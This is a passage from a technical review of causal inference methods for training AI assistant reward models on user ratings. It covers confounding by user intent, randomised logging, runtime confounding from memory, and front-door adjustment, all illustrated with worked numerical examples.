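*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) had already proposed a similar division of labour. Its goal is to find the language model whose texts would get the best average response from randomly chosen readers. A log can mislead because, for example, people who use hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it well. Many crowdsourced datasets avoid this problem because annotators receive texts at random.

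Let P_R(t) be the probability that the randomised dataset assigns text t to a reader, and P_f(t) the probability that language model f writes it. Causal preference optimisation (CPO) estimates the value of f as:

the average of [P_f(t) / P_R(t)] × R over the annotated texts

An extended version, DR-CPO, adds a reward model ŝ, which may come from a confounded log:

the average of [P_f(t) / P_R(t)] × (R − ŝ(t)) over the annotated texts, plus the average of ŝ(t) over texts that f writes

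If ŝ is 10 points too high everywhere, the second average is 10 points too high and the first is 10 points too low, so the errors cancel. The estimate stays unbiased however wrong ŝ is, provided P_R is known. An accurate ŝ makes the estimate less noisy.

To test this, Lin and colleagues trained ŝ on survey ratings with the sign reversed, so that the best texts looked worst. An assistant trained on this reward model alone became significantly worse, according to GPT-4's comparisons of its texts. DR-CPO even improved, which the researchers left for future work to explain. Reversing every rating is closer to sabotage than to realistic confounding. GPT-4's comparisons are also noisy. In a check on 200 pairs of texts, agreement between human judges was only 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and GPT-4 agreed with them about as much. The guarantee also assumes the true probabilities, but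 the researchers estimated P_R with a language model because this worked better in practice.

The correction also needs enough randomised data. When Jin and Syrgkanis applied a similar correction to the log-only method, 800 randomised ratings cut the error in its estimates of each system's value from 0.048 to 0.031. With 100 ratings, the error fell only to 0.046.

Annotators may differ from an assistant's users, so a developer who wants to know how users would react has to randomise within the product.

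### Randomness already present in deployment

Assistants already do some of this randomising, because language models sample their responses. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (Athey, Imbens and Ji, 2026) treats each such interaction as a "micro experiment" with one participant.

Suppose the system draws two responses to the same prompt and shows one of them at random. The informative cases are those in which one response has a certain feature and the other lacks it. The effect is then:

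E[R | only the shown response has the feature] − E[R | only the unshown response has it]

Every user in these cases was equally likely to end up in either group, so the groups have the same mix of intents, and the analyst doesn't need to know what they were.

Athey and colleagues give the example of factual content, which may please users who ask about homework and annoy those who ask about relationships. Suppose the two kinds of question are equally common, and 90% of homework answers and 10% of relationship answers contain facts. Facts raise approval from 70% to 80% for homework and lower it from 50% to 30% for relationships. In the raw log, factual answers get 75% approval and others get 52%, an apparent gain of 23 points. Pairs of answers that differ in factual content are equally common for both kinds of question. Among these pairs, approval is 55% when the user saw the factual answer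 and 60% when the user saw the other, so the estimated effect is −5 points, which is the correct average of +10 and −20.

The estimate includes the effect of anything else that tends to accompany the feature, such as length. Such an estimate is useful to a company deciding whether to instruct its assistant to be more factual, but a reward model has to score the details of individual responses. Prompts that always or never produce the feature also add nothing to the estimate.

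The company must log the response shown, at least one other response that the system could have shown, and the relative probability of the two. If it cannot record probabilities, it can store the exact input, the model version and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. It can then generate more responses later and estimate how often the feature appears, as long as the old model is still available. Generating a second response doubles the computation, but the company can do this for only a sample of conversations. Rejected candidates don't help if a fixed rule chose the response shown, because the user could not have seen them.

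Live tests can also provide randomised data. If a company randomly assigns users to different models, the users' ratings can serve as the experiment in Jin and Syrgkanis's design. A test of a friendlier system prompt (the model's standing instructions) can also serve as an instrumental variable for friendliness if it affects ratings only through friendliness.

Some systems choose among many prompts for each user, partly at random. In *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) try to learn from such logs which prompt works best. Each record contains the user and query, the chosen prompt, the resulting text and the user's reaction. Inverse-propensity weighting works poorly when there are many prompts, because some weights become enormous and there is no data on prompts the logging system never tried. Kiyohara and colleagues instead calculate weights for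 groups of similar texts, so a reaction to one text is evidence about every prompt that tends to produce similar texts.

### Deciding what to randomise

A company can also choose its logging policy with later analysis in mind. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, examine how to do this for recommender systems. Equal probabilities for all actions are the safest choice if the company knows nothing about ratings or about the policies it will later evaluate. Otherwise they can waste many observations. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations from a policy that favoured promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from uniform randomisation.

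For a known new policy, the best probability of logging action a is proportional to:

(how often the new policy takes a) × √(the share of users who like a)

Suppose a new version of an assistant would use one style in 10% of responses and another in the rest, and that 90% of users like the first style and 10% like the second. The formula gives the first style a logging probability of 25%. During data collection, 30% of users would be satisfied, compared with 18% under the new version. The estimate of the new version's value would also have about a quarter less variance than one from running that version directly.

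However, the formula needs the approval rates the company is trying to learn. Douglas and colleagues recommend pulling uncertain predictions towards the average. When the ideal policy is impractical, they suggest a "soft-greedy" policy that favours actions with high predicted ratings but sometimes takes others.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call for targeted interventions, which fits this approach. If ordinary users had almost never received technical responses, a company could show such responses to a few of them, chosen at random, instead of randomising every conversation.

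Randomisation can also help a company that prefers front-door adjustment. In *Cost-Aware Optimized Front-Door Experimental Design*, Mareis and Drton (2026) ask how to spend a limited measurement budget when a mediator is available. Estimating the link from action to mediator does not require outcomes, so their design records the action every time, the mediator in a random subset of cases, and the outcome in a random subset of those. The probability of each measurement depends on its cost and how much it would improve the estimate.

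In two front-door examples using data on proteins in human cells, the design covered 35% and 54% more cases for the same money and reduced the variance of the estimate by 23% and 32%, respectively. These gains assume linear relationships and a valid mediator, and the design does not correct bias from an invalid mediator.

Users' patience limits how many ratings an assistant can request. The design would request ratings most often when the mediator differs from what we would expect given the action. In the compound-interest example, these cases are detailed-mode answers without a worked example and standard-mode answers with one. The linear model does not strictly fit a yes-or-no mediator, but the same rule would request ratings more than twice as often in these cases as in the others.

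### The price of randomising

Randomisation gives some users worse answers. Overriding a user's choice of model gives some people a model they had reason to avoid, and uniform randomisation shows many people content that the company expects them to dislike. Sampling avoids most of this problem because it happens anyway, but it only reveals the effects of differences that the current model already produces.

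Ratings are also scarce. If 0.1% of responses get a reaction, as with hearts on Meta's assistant, collecting 400 ratings of each style takes 400,000 responses in that style. Detecting a 1-point difference instead of a 10-point one takes about a hundred times as many. Randomising responses also doesn't remove the bias from users who never react.

The results of a randomised experiment may not apply to later models. The experiment provides scores for the kinds of response that its models wrote, but reinforcement learning moves the assistant towards kinds that were rare or absent in the experiment. A one-off experiment could soon be out of date, so a company that retrains as often as Cursor would have to keep randomising a small share of its traffic.

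## Does intent still confound ratings once the prompt is logged?

Mediators, adjustment and randomisation all address the worry that a user's hidden intent affects both the response and its rating. A simple argument suggests that logging the prompt already removes this confounding. If the assistant receives only the prompt and logged context, X, and samples its response A with probabilities that depend only on X, then intent can affect A only through what the user typed.

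### Checking each path

In this account, the graph has the arrows U → X, U → R, X → A, A → R and X → R, but none from U to A. The arrow from X to R is included because how good an answer is depends on the question.

Apart from the random numbers used in sampling, which have nothing to do with the user, only X has an arrow into A. That leaves two back-door paths, A ← X → R and A ← X ← U → R, and holding X fixed blocks both. Therefore:

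E[R | do(A=a), X=x] = E[R | A=a, X=x]

Among people who sent the same prompt, chance decided who got which response, much as in a randomised experiment.

The example of the medical experts shows this working. Suppose experts use clinical wording in 87.5% of their prompts and other users do so in 12.5% of theirs. The assistant answers clinical wording technically 90% of the time and everyday wording 10% of the time. Experts then receive technical responses 80% of the time and other users 20%, as before. The thumbs-up rates in the log are:

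| | Clinical wording | Everyday wording | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical response | 72.5% | 27.5% | 50% |
| Plain response | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Technical responses still average 68% in the raw log, but comparing responses to prompts with the same wording gives the true average of 50%, without any record of who is an expert. The comparison also shows that technical responses are the better choice for prompts with clinical wording.

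Jin and Syrgkanis consider the assumption natural for stateless systems, whose output depends only on the input and internal randomness, not on who is asking. Their framework covers only single exchanges, but a reward model that scores one response at a time can handle longer conversations by including the earlier turns in X, because the assistant received those turns and they are logged.

The case for front-door adjustment in assistant logs relied on the same assumption. Where that assumption holds, a developer who only wants to score responses can compare their ratings directly and doesn't need a mediator.

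### Inputs missing from the training data

According to *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a chatbot receives the prompt along with the provider's instructions, the chat so far, memories the user asked it to keep, and memories inferred from past chats. If a developer trains a reward model on prompts and responses alone, any of the other inputs can reopen a path from intent to the response.

Memory is the clearest case. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a new memory system for ChatGPT that uses a background process to learn from many conversations and supply context to later ones. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* gives the example of a user who has talked about photography and later plans a trip to Singapore, where the itinerary might include good spots for street photography. A photographer will probably like that itinerary more than most people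 would, but the request doesn't mention photography. A reward model trained on such cases could learn that Singapore itineraries should include photography.

The effect can be large. Suppose the assistant's memory records which users are medical experts, and the assistant now writes technically for 90% of experts and 10% of other users, however they word their prompts.

| Thumbs-up rate for technical responses | Clinical wording | Everyday wording | Average of the two |
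|---|---|---|---|
| In the log | 79% | 54% | 66% |
| If every user received one | 72.5% | 27.5% | 50% |

Plain responses still get 60%, so a developer who adjusts for wording would again conclude that technical writing is better on average.

In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste identical prompts into their own chats, and compared the answers with those from repeated calls to the same models without any user history. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history and 35% of the time in users' chats. Some of this difference may come from settings that all chat users share, such as the provider's instructions. But adding an invented user profile to the calls without a history tended to produce even more variety than the real accounts did, so information about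 users could account for the difference. They also put unrelated chat histories before each of 514 multiple-choice questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini then gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten runs without a history. The study collected no ratings, so it is evidence that missing inputs change responses, but not that they also affect ratings, which confounding requires as well.

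A randomised trial at Google DeepMind provides some evidence on the other half. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an assistant on five consecutive days. For two of the three groups, the system prompt contained a summary of the participant, drawn either from a survey or from the earlier sessions. Repeated use changed how competent and useful participants found the assistant, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. This is mildly reassuring about personalisation, but it suggests that length of use is another confounder. In a real log, people who have used an assistant for longer have more memories stored, which changes the responses they get, and their long use may also change how they rate.

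Users can also choose their model, which is why short summaries wrongly beat long ones in the earlier example, by 71% to 66%. If the log records the choice, a developer can repair this. Among users of model S, short summaries get 75% and long ones 52%. Among users of model L, the rates are 35% and 68%. Averaging the two groups equally gives 55% and 60%, the same as in the experiment. (This is the second link of the front-door formula, with the choice of model as the action.)

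Less obvious inputs can cause the same problem. A reward model that processes only text cannot use an uploaded photograph. If a provider releases a new version to paying subscribers first, and subscribers rate more generously, the traits of its responses will look better than they are.

### When the log has the variable but the reward model cannot use it

A provider may store all these inputs and still be unable to give them to the reward model. Privacy rules may forbid it, or the prompts used in later training may have no user attached. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova named this situation in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020). In one of their examples, child-abuse hotline workers decide which reports to investigate based partly on what they hear. The calls are recorded, but the risk-prediction software cannot process them in time to help with the decision.

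The common practice is to drop the unavailable variables from training as well. Coston and colleagues give the resulting bias. With Z for the dropped variables, it is:

bias(x, a) = Σ_z E[R | x, a, z] × (P(z | x, a) − P(z | x))

In the example with memory, experts send 12.5% of the prompts in everyday wording but receive 56% of the technical responses to those prompts. The bias is therefore 0.8 × (0.5625 − 0.125) + 0.2 × (0.4375 − 0.875) = 0.26, the 26-point gap in the table above. Guessing Z from the prompt when the reward model is in use doesn't help, because the guess adds no information beyond the prompt.

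In their remedy, the developer first trains a model that uses Z to predict ratings. A second model, without Z, then learns the average of those predictions over everyone who sent the prompt, whichever response they received. For a technical answer to everyday wording, the first model predicts 80% for experts and 20% for others, and the average over all senders is the correct 27.5%. With free text, a developer could generate new responses without access to Z, score them with the first model and train the reward model on the scores. A refined version also estimates how likely each action was, given X and Z, so that the remaining bias depends on the product of the errors in that estimate and in the predicted ratings. Both versions need overlap, so they fail if memory makes the assistant write technically for every expert and for nobody else.

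*Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to sequences of decisions. Each weight is the new policy's probability of an action, given only the variables available at deployment, divided by the logging policy's probability of that action, given all recorded variables. In simulations with 8,000 sequences of five steps, the standard method, which discarded the variables unavailable at deployment, learned worse policies as the confounding grew. The corrected method's performance stayed close to that of a learner that kept those variables throughout.

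In a simulator of Alzheimer's treatment, however, the correction made little difference, even though the researchers had withheld six variables that influenced the logged decisions. Knowing one of them, the disease subtype, when choosing the treatment did help. So a variable may be worth knowing even if omitting it causes little bias. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a reward model that scores a response for a particular kind of user.

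Leaving out these variables can also make uncertainty estimates misleading. In *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding*, Barnatchez, Josey and colleagues (2026) constructed intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes. When they ignored the confounding, the share of outcomes inside the intervals moved further from 90% as the confounding became more severe. The share was too high with one construction method and too low with another.

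### Prompts that occur only once

Even with complete inputs, the argument relies on comparing different responses to the same prompt. Logs contain few such comparisons because nearly every prompt occurs once and gets one response. A reward model therefore has to pool ratings across prompts, so its score for a response depends partly on how people who wanted other things rated similar responses to other prompts.

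If a reward model ignored wording in the first example, it would score technical responses at 68%, as in the raw log. A model that only partly captured the difference between clinical and everyday prompts would score them between 50% and 68%. Real reward models can detect medical vocabulary, but they may miss subtler signs of what a user wants. Han and colleagues warn that their model of "Love" reactions, used alone, would give too much weight to a narrow dimension, mainly positive tone. Pooling could contribute to this if contented users tend to have cheerful conversations, although a warm tone may also earn "Love" reactions directly.

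This is a problem of overlap and modelling, not identification. Identification concerns what unlimited data would reveal. If the assistant samples its responses from X alone, unlimited data would contain each prompt many times with many different responses, and comparing their ratings would give the right answer. If the responses also depended on a hidden input, the comparison would be wrong even with unlimited data. The one exception arises when systems exclude the least likely words when sampling, as many do, because this makes some responses to a given prompt impossible. The log contains no ratings of those responses, so they can only be estimated from similar cases.

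Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the statistical problem in an experiment without confounding by intent. The experiment used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 for qualities including truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of responses. Each reward model learned from 15,000 pairs without access to the scores. They varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. They then tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better.

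| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, qualities in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the row for 0.6 is the most realistic. In that row, accuracy falls by 8.1 points on the conflicting pairs. But it falls by 4.8 points even at a correlation of 0, presumably because such pairs are harder to judge, so the correlation adds only about 3 points to the drop.

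A model can learn how much each of the two qualities matters only from pairs in which they conflict. If the scores were normally distributed, half of the pairs would conflict at a correlation of 0, about 30% at 0.6 and 14% at 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the result a statistical issue rather than a fundamental failure of identifiability. In their other experiment, on helpfulness and harmlessness, some combinations never occurred, which is a more serious problem. The UltraFeedback experiment tests a correlation between two features of the response, so it is only an analogy for a correlation between a response and the intent behind the prompt.

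*Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification* (Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from a live system at the advertising company Criteo. It studied models that predict clicks from the context and the action, which in the live tests was the layout of a banner. Context can change the chance of a click about a hundredfold, while choosing a good recommendation over an average one changes it less than twofold. The past policy also tended to choose certain actions in certain contexts, so a model with every relevant feature can still credit an action with part of the context's effect, especially under regularisation, the usual penalty on complicated models.

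Their solution is to compare actions within the same context. They keep only the cases with a click, and for each one they draw an alternative action from the logging policy in the same context. A classifier then learns to tell the action that got the click from the alternative. The odds it assigns to an action should equal:

P(click | action, context) / P(click | context)

An action with 1.5 times the average click rate gets odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%, whether the context usually gets many clicks or almost none. In simulations, the direct model did better than the new method with 10,000 examples, but its normalised reward then levelled off at 0.83 with 100,000 examples and 0.84 with 500,000. With 500,000 examples, the new method reached 0.92. More data will not correct the attribution if the model is too simple or the penalty too heavy.

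Criteo then ran randomised tests on real traffic. With all features, the new method got 0.4% to 0.5% more clicks than the production model. When the team removed some features for privacy reasons, the direct model lost 5% to 8% of clicks, while the new method lost 1% to 2%. Gilotte and colleagues conclude that confounding caused most of the direct model's loss. For this product, missing inputs did far more damage than pooling did when the inputs were complete. Pooling may matter more for assistants, because free text varies much more than banner layouts.

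An assistant's provider could copy the method by rerunning the model on the stored input for each response that got a thumbs-up, then training a classifier to tell the original responses from the new ones.

### Different people behind the same prompt

People who send the same prompt can still want different things. In the first example, 12.5% of the clinical prompts came from non-experts. The 72.5% figure for technical responses is an average of 80% for experts and 20% for non-experts, weighted by how many of each sent such prompts. It is a correct estimate because the target is an average over those same users. But it may be wrong for a different audience, and it doesn't show which users the response suits badly.

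With pairwise comparisons, the model doesn't even learn an ordinary average. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's feedback but is not an input to the reward model. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of responses equally common, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that it beats the others:

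Borda count of a = average over the responses b of P(a beats b)

Suppose 60% of the people who send a prompt rank a detailed answer first, a short one second and a vague one last. The other 40% rank the short answer first, the vague one second and the detailed one last. The detailed answer wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the others. The short answer wins 40% against the detailed one and 100% against the vague one, which averages to 70%. The reward model therefore scores the short answer highest, although most users prefer the detailed one. Without the vague answer, the detailed one would have scored highest.

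Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from poorer families. Suppose including the information lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average effect is +3.2 points, but answers without the information win 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer them. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

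A model trained to predict single ratings learns the average rating, so it avoids the Borda count. If people rated their benefit on a numerical scale, that average would reflect how much they cared. An average of thumbs-up ratings does not, because a response that saves someone's education counts the same as one that was mildly convenient.

Hidden context is a separate problem from confounding, and it would remain even if a company randomised every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest detecting it by using a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores for each response, then calculating how much of the variation in scores the text explains. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, that share was 0.89 for helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined, using one version of the model. The drop correctly indicates that annotators were judging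 by two different standards, but a low value does not show whether the hidden context also affected the responses.

### Checking a particular product

The argument that the logged prompt is enough is strong for a service that sends the model only a fixed instruction and the user's text, where pooling is the main concern. It fails for a consumer assistant with memory unless the training data include what the memory supplied.

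A provider can start by auditing the log, listing everything that influenced each response and checking that it was recorded. The list should cover the exact memory text, images, retrieved documents, the model version and the rule that chose that version. The memory summary that ChatGPT users see is not an adequate record, because OpenAI says it does not necessarily include every detail or source that the memory can draw on. An outside researcher therefore can't complete the audit without the company's help.

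The provider can test the audit by rerunning the model on the logged inputs. If the inputs are complete, a classifier should be unable to tell the original responses from the new ones, even with access to the user's account history. If the history helps the classifier, some information about the user reached the model without being logged.

The decisive check is to compare the reward model's predictions for randomised responses with the ratings users give them. The provider could generate these responses for a small random share of traffic, using the prompt alone, with memory off and the model chosen at random. In the example with memory, the approval rate predicted from the log for technical answers to everyday wording is 54%, but the true rate is 27.5%. About 30 randomised ratings of such answers would give an 80% chance of detecting the error. Real discrepancies are likely to be smaller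 and to need many more ratings, and the check still leaves out users who never rate.

If the predictions are wrong, the provider can retrain with the complete inputs, using the two-step method for any inputs the reward model cannot have. Any error that disappears after retraining came from a missing input, while any that remains probably comes from pooling. The provider can reduce the remaining error by collecting ratings of several responses to the same prompt.

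## Can anything in a log serve as the mediator?

A developer can use front-door adjustment only if the log contains a mediator M that, among users with the same prompt and logged context X, meets Pearl's three conditions and has overlap.

Whether any logged variable can serve as the mediator depends on what A stands for. The obvious choice for A is the response, since that is what a reward model scores. But A can also be the model or mode the user picked, in which case the response becomes the mediator. The table assumes the log contains every input the assistant received, including anything from memory.

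| Action | Mediator | Carries the whole effect? | Free of confounding with the action? | Does the action block confounding with the rating? | Overlap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Reading time or gaze | No | Yes | No, patience and interest affect both | For broad kinds of response |
| Response | Copying | No | Yes | No, the user's purpose affects both | For broad kinds of response |
| Response | Follow-up message | No | Yes | No, and it may come after the rating | For broad kinds of response |
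| Response | Length or another fixed feature | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model or mode | Full text of the response | Doubtful because of speed, brand and price | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Model or mode | A few labels for the response | Doubtful, and the rest of the text matters too | Yes | Only if no unlabelled feature accompanies the labels | Usually |

### Reading, copying and replying

A user's interaction with a response seems a natural mediator, and a website can record much of it. For *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) collected 1,336 question-and-answer sessions from 59 crowd workers. About every 0.1 seconds, their site logged the mouse position and a webcam-based estimate of where the worker was looking on the screen. Each worker asked at least three questions about a topic, and one of four language models, chosen at random, answered.

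In 695 sessions, the workers compared two responses side by side. Reward models given only the text predicted the preferred response about 55% of the time, little better than guessing. A model that also used mouse and gaze data reached 64%. The researchers picked its 50 inputs using all the sessions, including those used for testing, so the 61% they got without this selection is more reliable. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, partly because people have to scroll through a long response to read it.

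The behaviour therefore contains information about preferences, but that doesn't make it a mediator. Chang and colleagues attribute the result to users spending more time on a response they like and tending to finish it. In that case the user's opinion affects the reading time, whereas a mediator would have to affect the opinion. Wu and Robeva (2026), in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion*, give a small example of the error this can cause. The action has no effect on the outcome, but both affect the supposed mediator. The true probability of the outcome is 1/2 under either action. The front-door formula gives 8/15 for one action and, by the same calculation, 7/15 for the other, so the estimated effect is about 7 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

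Reading also depends on the reader. Some workers read steadily to the end, some kept going back, and some hardly read the response at all. A patient user may both read more and rate more generously. Neither holding the response fixed nor randomising the model solves this, because patience can still affect both reading and ratings. Layout also affected reading, as workers got through the left-hand response faster than the right-hand one.

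Copying has the same weakness. Someone writing an essay may copy a good paragraph, while someone checking a date reads the answer and leaves. If essay writers also rate differently, the user's purpose confounds the relationship between copying and rating. Copying also doesn't carry the response's whole effect on the rating, since a response can please a user who has no reason to copy it. Follow-up messages are even worse mediators because many arrive after the rating, so they cannot have caused it, and others just express the rating in words.

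These signals may still be useful for training. Chang and colleagues trained eight small language models on preferences that a reward model had predicted from mouse data and basic text features. An AI judge scored the models' responses 0.35 points higher on a ten-point scale after this training, compared with a gain of 0.12 points with a text-only reward model. Adding gaze data made the predictions more accurate but reduced the gain to 0.19, perhaps because webcam gaze data are noisy. The reward model takes user behaviour as an input, so a developer has to show each new response to users before scoring it. Front-door adjustment would also require this, because P(m | a) for a new response would be the distribution of reading times that it produces.

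### Features fixed by the response

Length avoids the problem of hidden intent. Once we know the text, we know its length, and no trait of the user can change it. But this also means that length never varies for a given response, and the formula needs it to vary. If m(a) is the length of response a, the front-door formula reduces to:

P(r | do(a), x) = Σ_a′ P(a′ | x) P(r | a′, m(a), x)

To score a 300-word response, the developer would need to know how users rated a certain 100-word response when it had 300 words, which never happens. A statistical model would still produce a number, but only by extrapolating.

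The same objection applies to mediators that a neural network computes. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work that uses a network's intermediate features as the mediator between its input and its output. If the network is deterministic, the input fixes those features, just as a text fixes its own length. *Modeling Endogenous Logic* (2026), on recommending items from several kinds of user behaviour, uses a model to generate the mediator from the logged behaviour and calls the result a deterministic approximation. If that behaviour is also the action, the mediator cannot vary once the action is fixed.

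### The choice of model or mode

From here on, A is the model or mode that the user chose, and M is the response. Intent may affect both the choice and the rating, but if the log is complete, intent can affect the response only through A and X because of how the product works. In *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017) make a similar point about recommender systems, where the researcher typically knows or controls the rule that assigns the recommendation.

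A "regenerate" button can let a user's intent affect M after all, because a user who keeps asking for another answer until one suits them has selected the response they finally rate. The developer could keep only ratings of first answers, but users who dislike a first answer may press the button instead of rating it.

Jin and Syrgkanis use the same causal structure in their design with a log, an experiment and a simulator. They say that without randomisation no amount of logged data can identify the value of a model. But their graph satisfies Pearl's three conditions once the prompt is fixed, so the front-door formula would identify that value from the log alone if the models' responses overlapped enough. In the earlier example of short and long summaries, both models wrote both possible responses, and averaging over the users' choice of model gave exactly the approval rates that the experiment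 found. Jin and Syrgkanis are still right in practice, but because real models almost never write the same text, not because of hidden intent.

The other doubt concerns the direct path, because the choice of model can affect the rating without changing the text. A slower mode makes users wait, an expensive one uses up their allowance, and users may favor a famous name before they read the answer. Speed varies from one answer to the next, so a developer who logs it can include it in the mediator along with the text. That doesn't work for brand or price, which have the same problem as length because they are fixed by the choice of model.

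### Half of the formula is a reward model

The second part of the front-door formula, which PESCAL also uses, is:

g(x, m) = Σ_a′ P(a′ | x) E[R | x, a′, m]

It takes a prompt and a response and returns an expected rating, so it is already a reward model. An ordinary reward model, which doesn't know which mode the user chose, learns something slightly different:

E[R | x, m] = Σ_a′ P(a′ | x, m) E[R | x, a′, m]

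Only the weights differ. In the compound-interest example, A was the mode and M was whether the answer contained a worked example. The ordinary model scored answers with a worked example 0.02 higher, while g gives the true effect of −0.10. The weights differ there because the detailed mode, whose users were generous raters, produced 70% of the answers with a worked example, although only half of all users chose it.

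To build such a model, a developer would train a network to predict ratings from the prompt, the response and the mode. To score a response, the developer would run the network once for each mode and average the predictions, weighted by how often people who send such prompts choose each mode. If the company trains a separate assistant for each mode's users, it can skip the averaging and use the prediction for that mode.

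This half of the formula is back-door adjustment for A and X, so scoring responses doesn't require M to mediate the whole effect of A. If users like a mode for its speed, the adjustment removes that effect along with the other differences between modes. The only remaining requirements are Pearl's third condition and overlap.

A developer needs the other half, P(m | a, x), only to judge models or modes. For training a reward model, the choice of model is another logged variable to adjust for.

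### How much a failed condition matters

The compound-interest example can also show how a wrong assumption leads to a wrong decision. Suppose users like something about the detailed mode other than its answers, and this raises approval by 10 points. The true effect of the mode becomes −0.04 + 0.10 = +0.06. Approval in detailed mode rises equally for answers with and without a worked example, so the comparison within each mode doesn't change. The front-door formula still gives −0.04, and the company would discourage a mode that raises approval.

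Now suppose there is no direct effect, but intent affects the answer by a route missing from the log, such as a memory of earlier chats:

P(M=1 | A, U) = 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.2U

Here U is 1 for users who are studying and 0 for the rest. The mode still makes a worked example 40 points more likely, so its true effect is still −0.04. But in the log, 76% of detailed answers and 24% of standard ones contain a worked example, a gap of 52 points. Within each mode, students now get worked examples more often than other users do, and students rate generously. The adjusted scores are 0.494 with an example and 0.506 without one, a difference of only −0.012. Multiplying the two differences gives 0.52 × (−0.012), or about −0.006.

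The last row of the table uses 0.15 + 0.4A + 0.3U, a somewhat stronger influence of intent.

| Situation | True effect of the mode | Raw difference in the log | Front-door estimate | Adjusted effect of a worked example (true value −0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | −0.04 | +0.26 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Direct effect of +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.36 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Intent shifts M by 20 points | −0.04 | +0.25 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
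| Intent shifts M by 30 points | −0.04 | +0.24 | +0.026 | +0.045 |

The front-door estimate is closer to the truth than the raw difference in every row, so an imperfect mediator can still be better than none. But a developer needs the right sign to make the right choice, and the estimate can easily have the wrong one. For reward models, the last column matters most. A direct effect leaves it unchanged, while an unlogged influence of intent on the response nearly erases the lesson about worked examples and then reverses it. Auditing the assistant's inputs is therefore more useful to a developer training a reward model than arguing about brand or price.

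### Reading the estimate as an indirect effect

When the mode has a direct effect, the −0.04 is the wrong answer to the original question but the right answer to another. Fulcher and colleagues proved that the front-door formula then identifies the part of the effect that passes through the mediator. They call their version the population intervention indirect effect:

PIIE(a) = E[R] − E[R(A, M(a))]

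M(a) is the value the mediator would take under action a. R(A, M(a)) is the rating the user would give if they kept the action they chose but the mediator took the value M(a).

In the example with a direct effect, average approval in the log is 55%. If users kept their modes, with everything they like about them, but the assistant wrote every answer as it does in standard mode, approval would be 57%. The indirect effect is therefore −0.02, which is half of the −0.04 above because only half the users chose the detailed mode. A company training an assistant can change the text but not the appeal of a brand, so the indirect effect may be what it wants to know.

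This reading replaces full mediation with a "cross-world" assumption, as *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model* (2023) points out. The assumption relates the rating a user would give in one mode to the answer the assistant would write in another, and no experiment can observe both in the same conversation. It is more plausible for an assistant than for most human behaviour, because the random numbers used in sampling don't depend on the user. It fails if the mode changes some other feature, such as length, that affects both the presence of a worked example and the rating.

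Fulcher and colleagues applied the method to a maternal health programme in Zanzibar. An app sorted 4,102 pregnant women by risk and calculated the mediator, which was the amount each should save for the delivery. It usually recommended a higher amount for women at high risk because they had to travel to a referral hospital. Poverty, which the programme didn't record, may link risk to savings. The researchers wanted to know whether the recommendation itself had affected how much the women saved.

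Fulcher and colleagues' simplest estimate was that the higher recommendations raised average savings by $0.22 (95% interval $0.15 to $0.30). Only 18% of the women were at high risk, so this is about $1.20 for each of them. A more robust estimator gave $0.14 (−$0.03 to $0.32). They concluded that the recommendations had an effect, but the second interval includes zero, so the evidence is weak. The setting is still a good model for an assistant, because a known rule produced the mediator and the women's circumstances confounded the relationship between risk and savings.

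### Overlap between models' texts

One of the estimators in that study makes the overlap problem easy to see. It needs no model of the ratings. It takes the average, over all logged conversations, of:

R × P(m | a, x) / P(m | A, x)

Here A is the mode that the user chose and a is the mode under evaluation. Each rating gets more weight if mode a would have been more likely to produce that answer. To evaluate the detailed mode in the compound-interest example, detailed answers get a weight of 1. Standard answers get 0.7/0.3 = 2.33 if they contain a worked example and 0.3/0.7 = 0.43 if they don't. With the shares and approval rates from the log, the average is:

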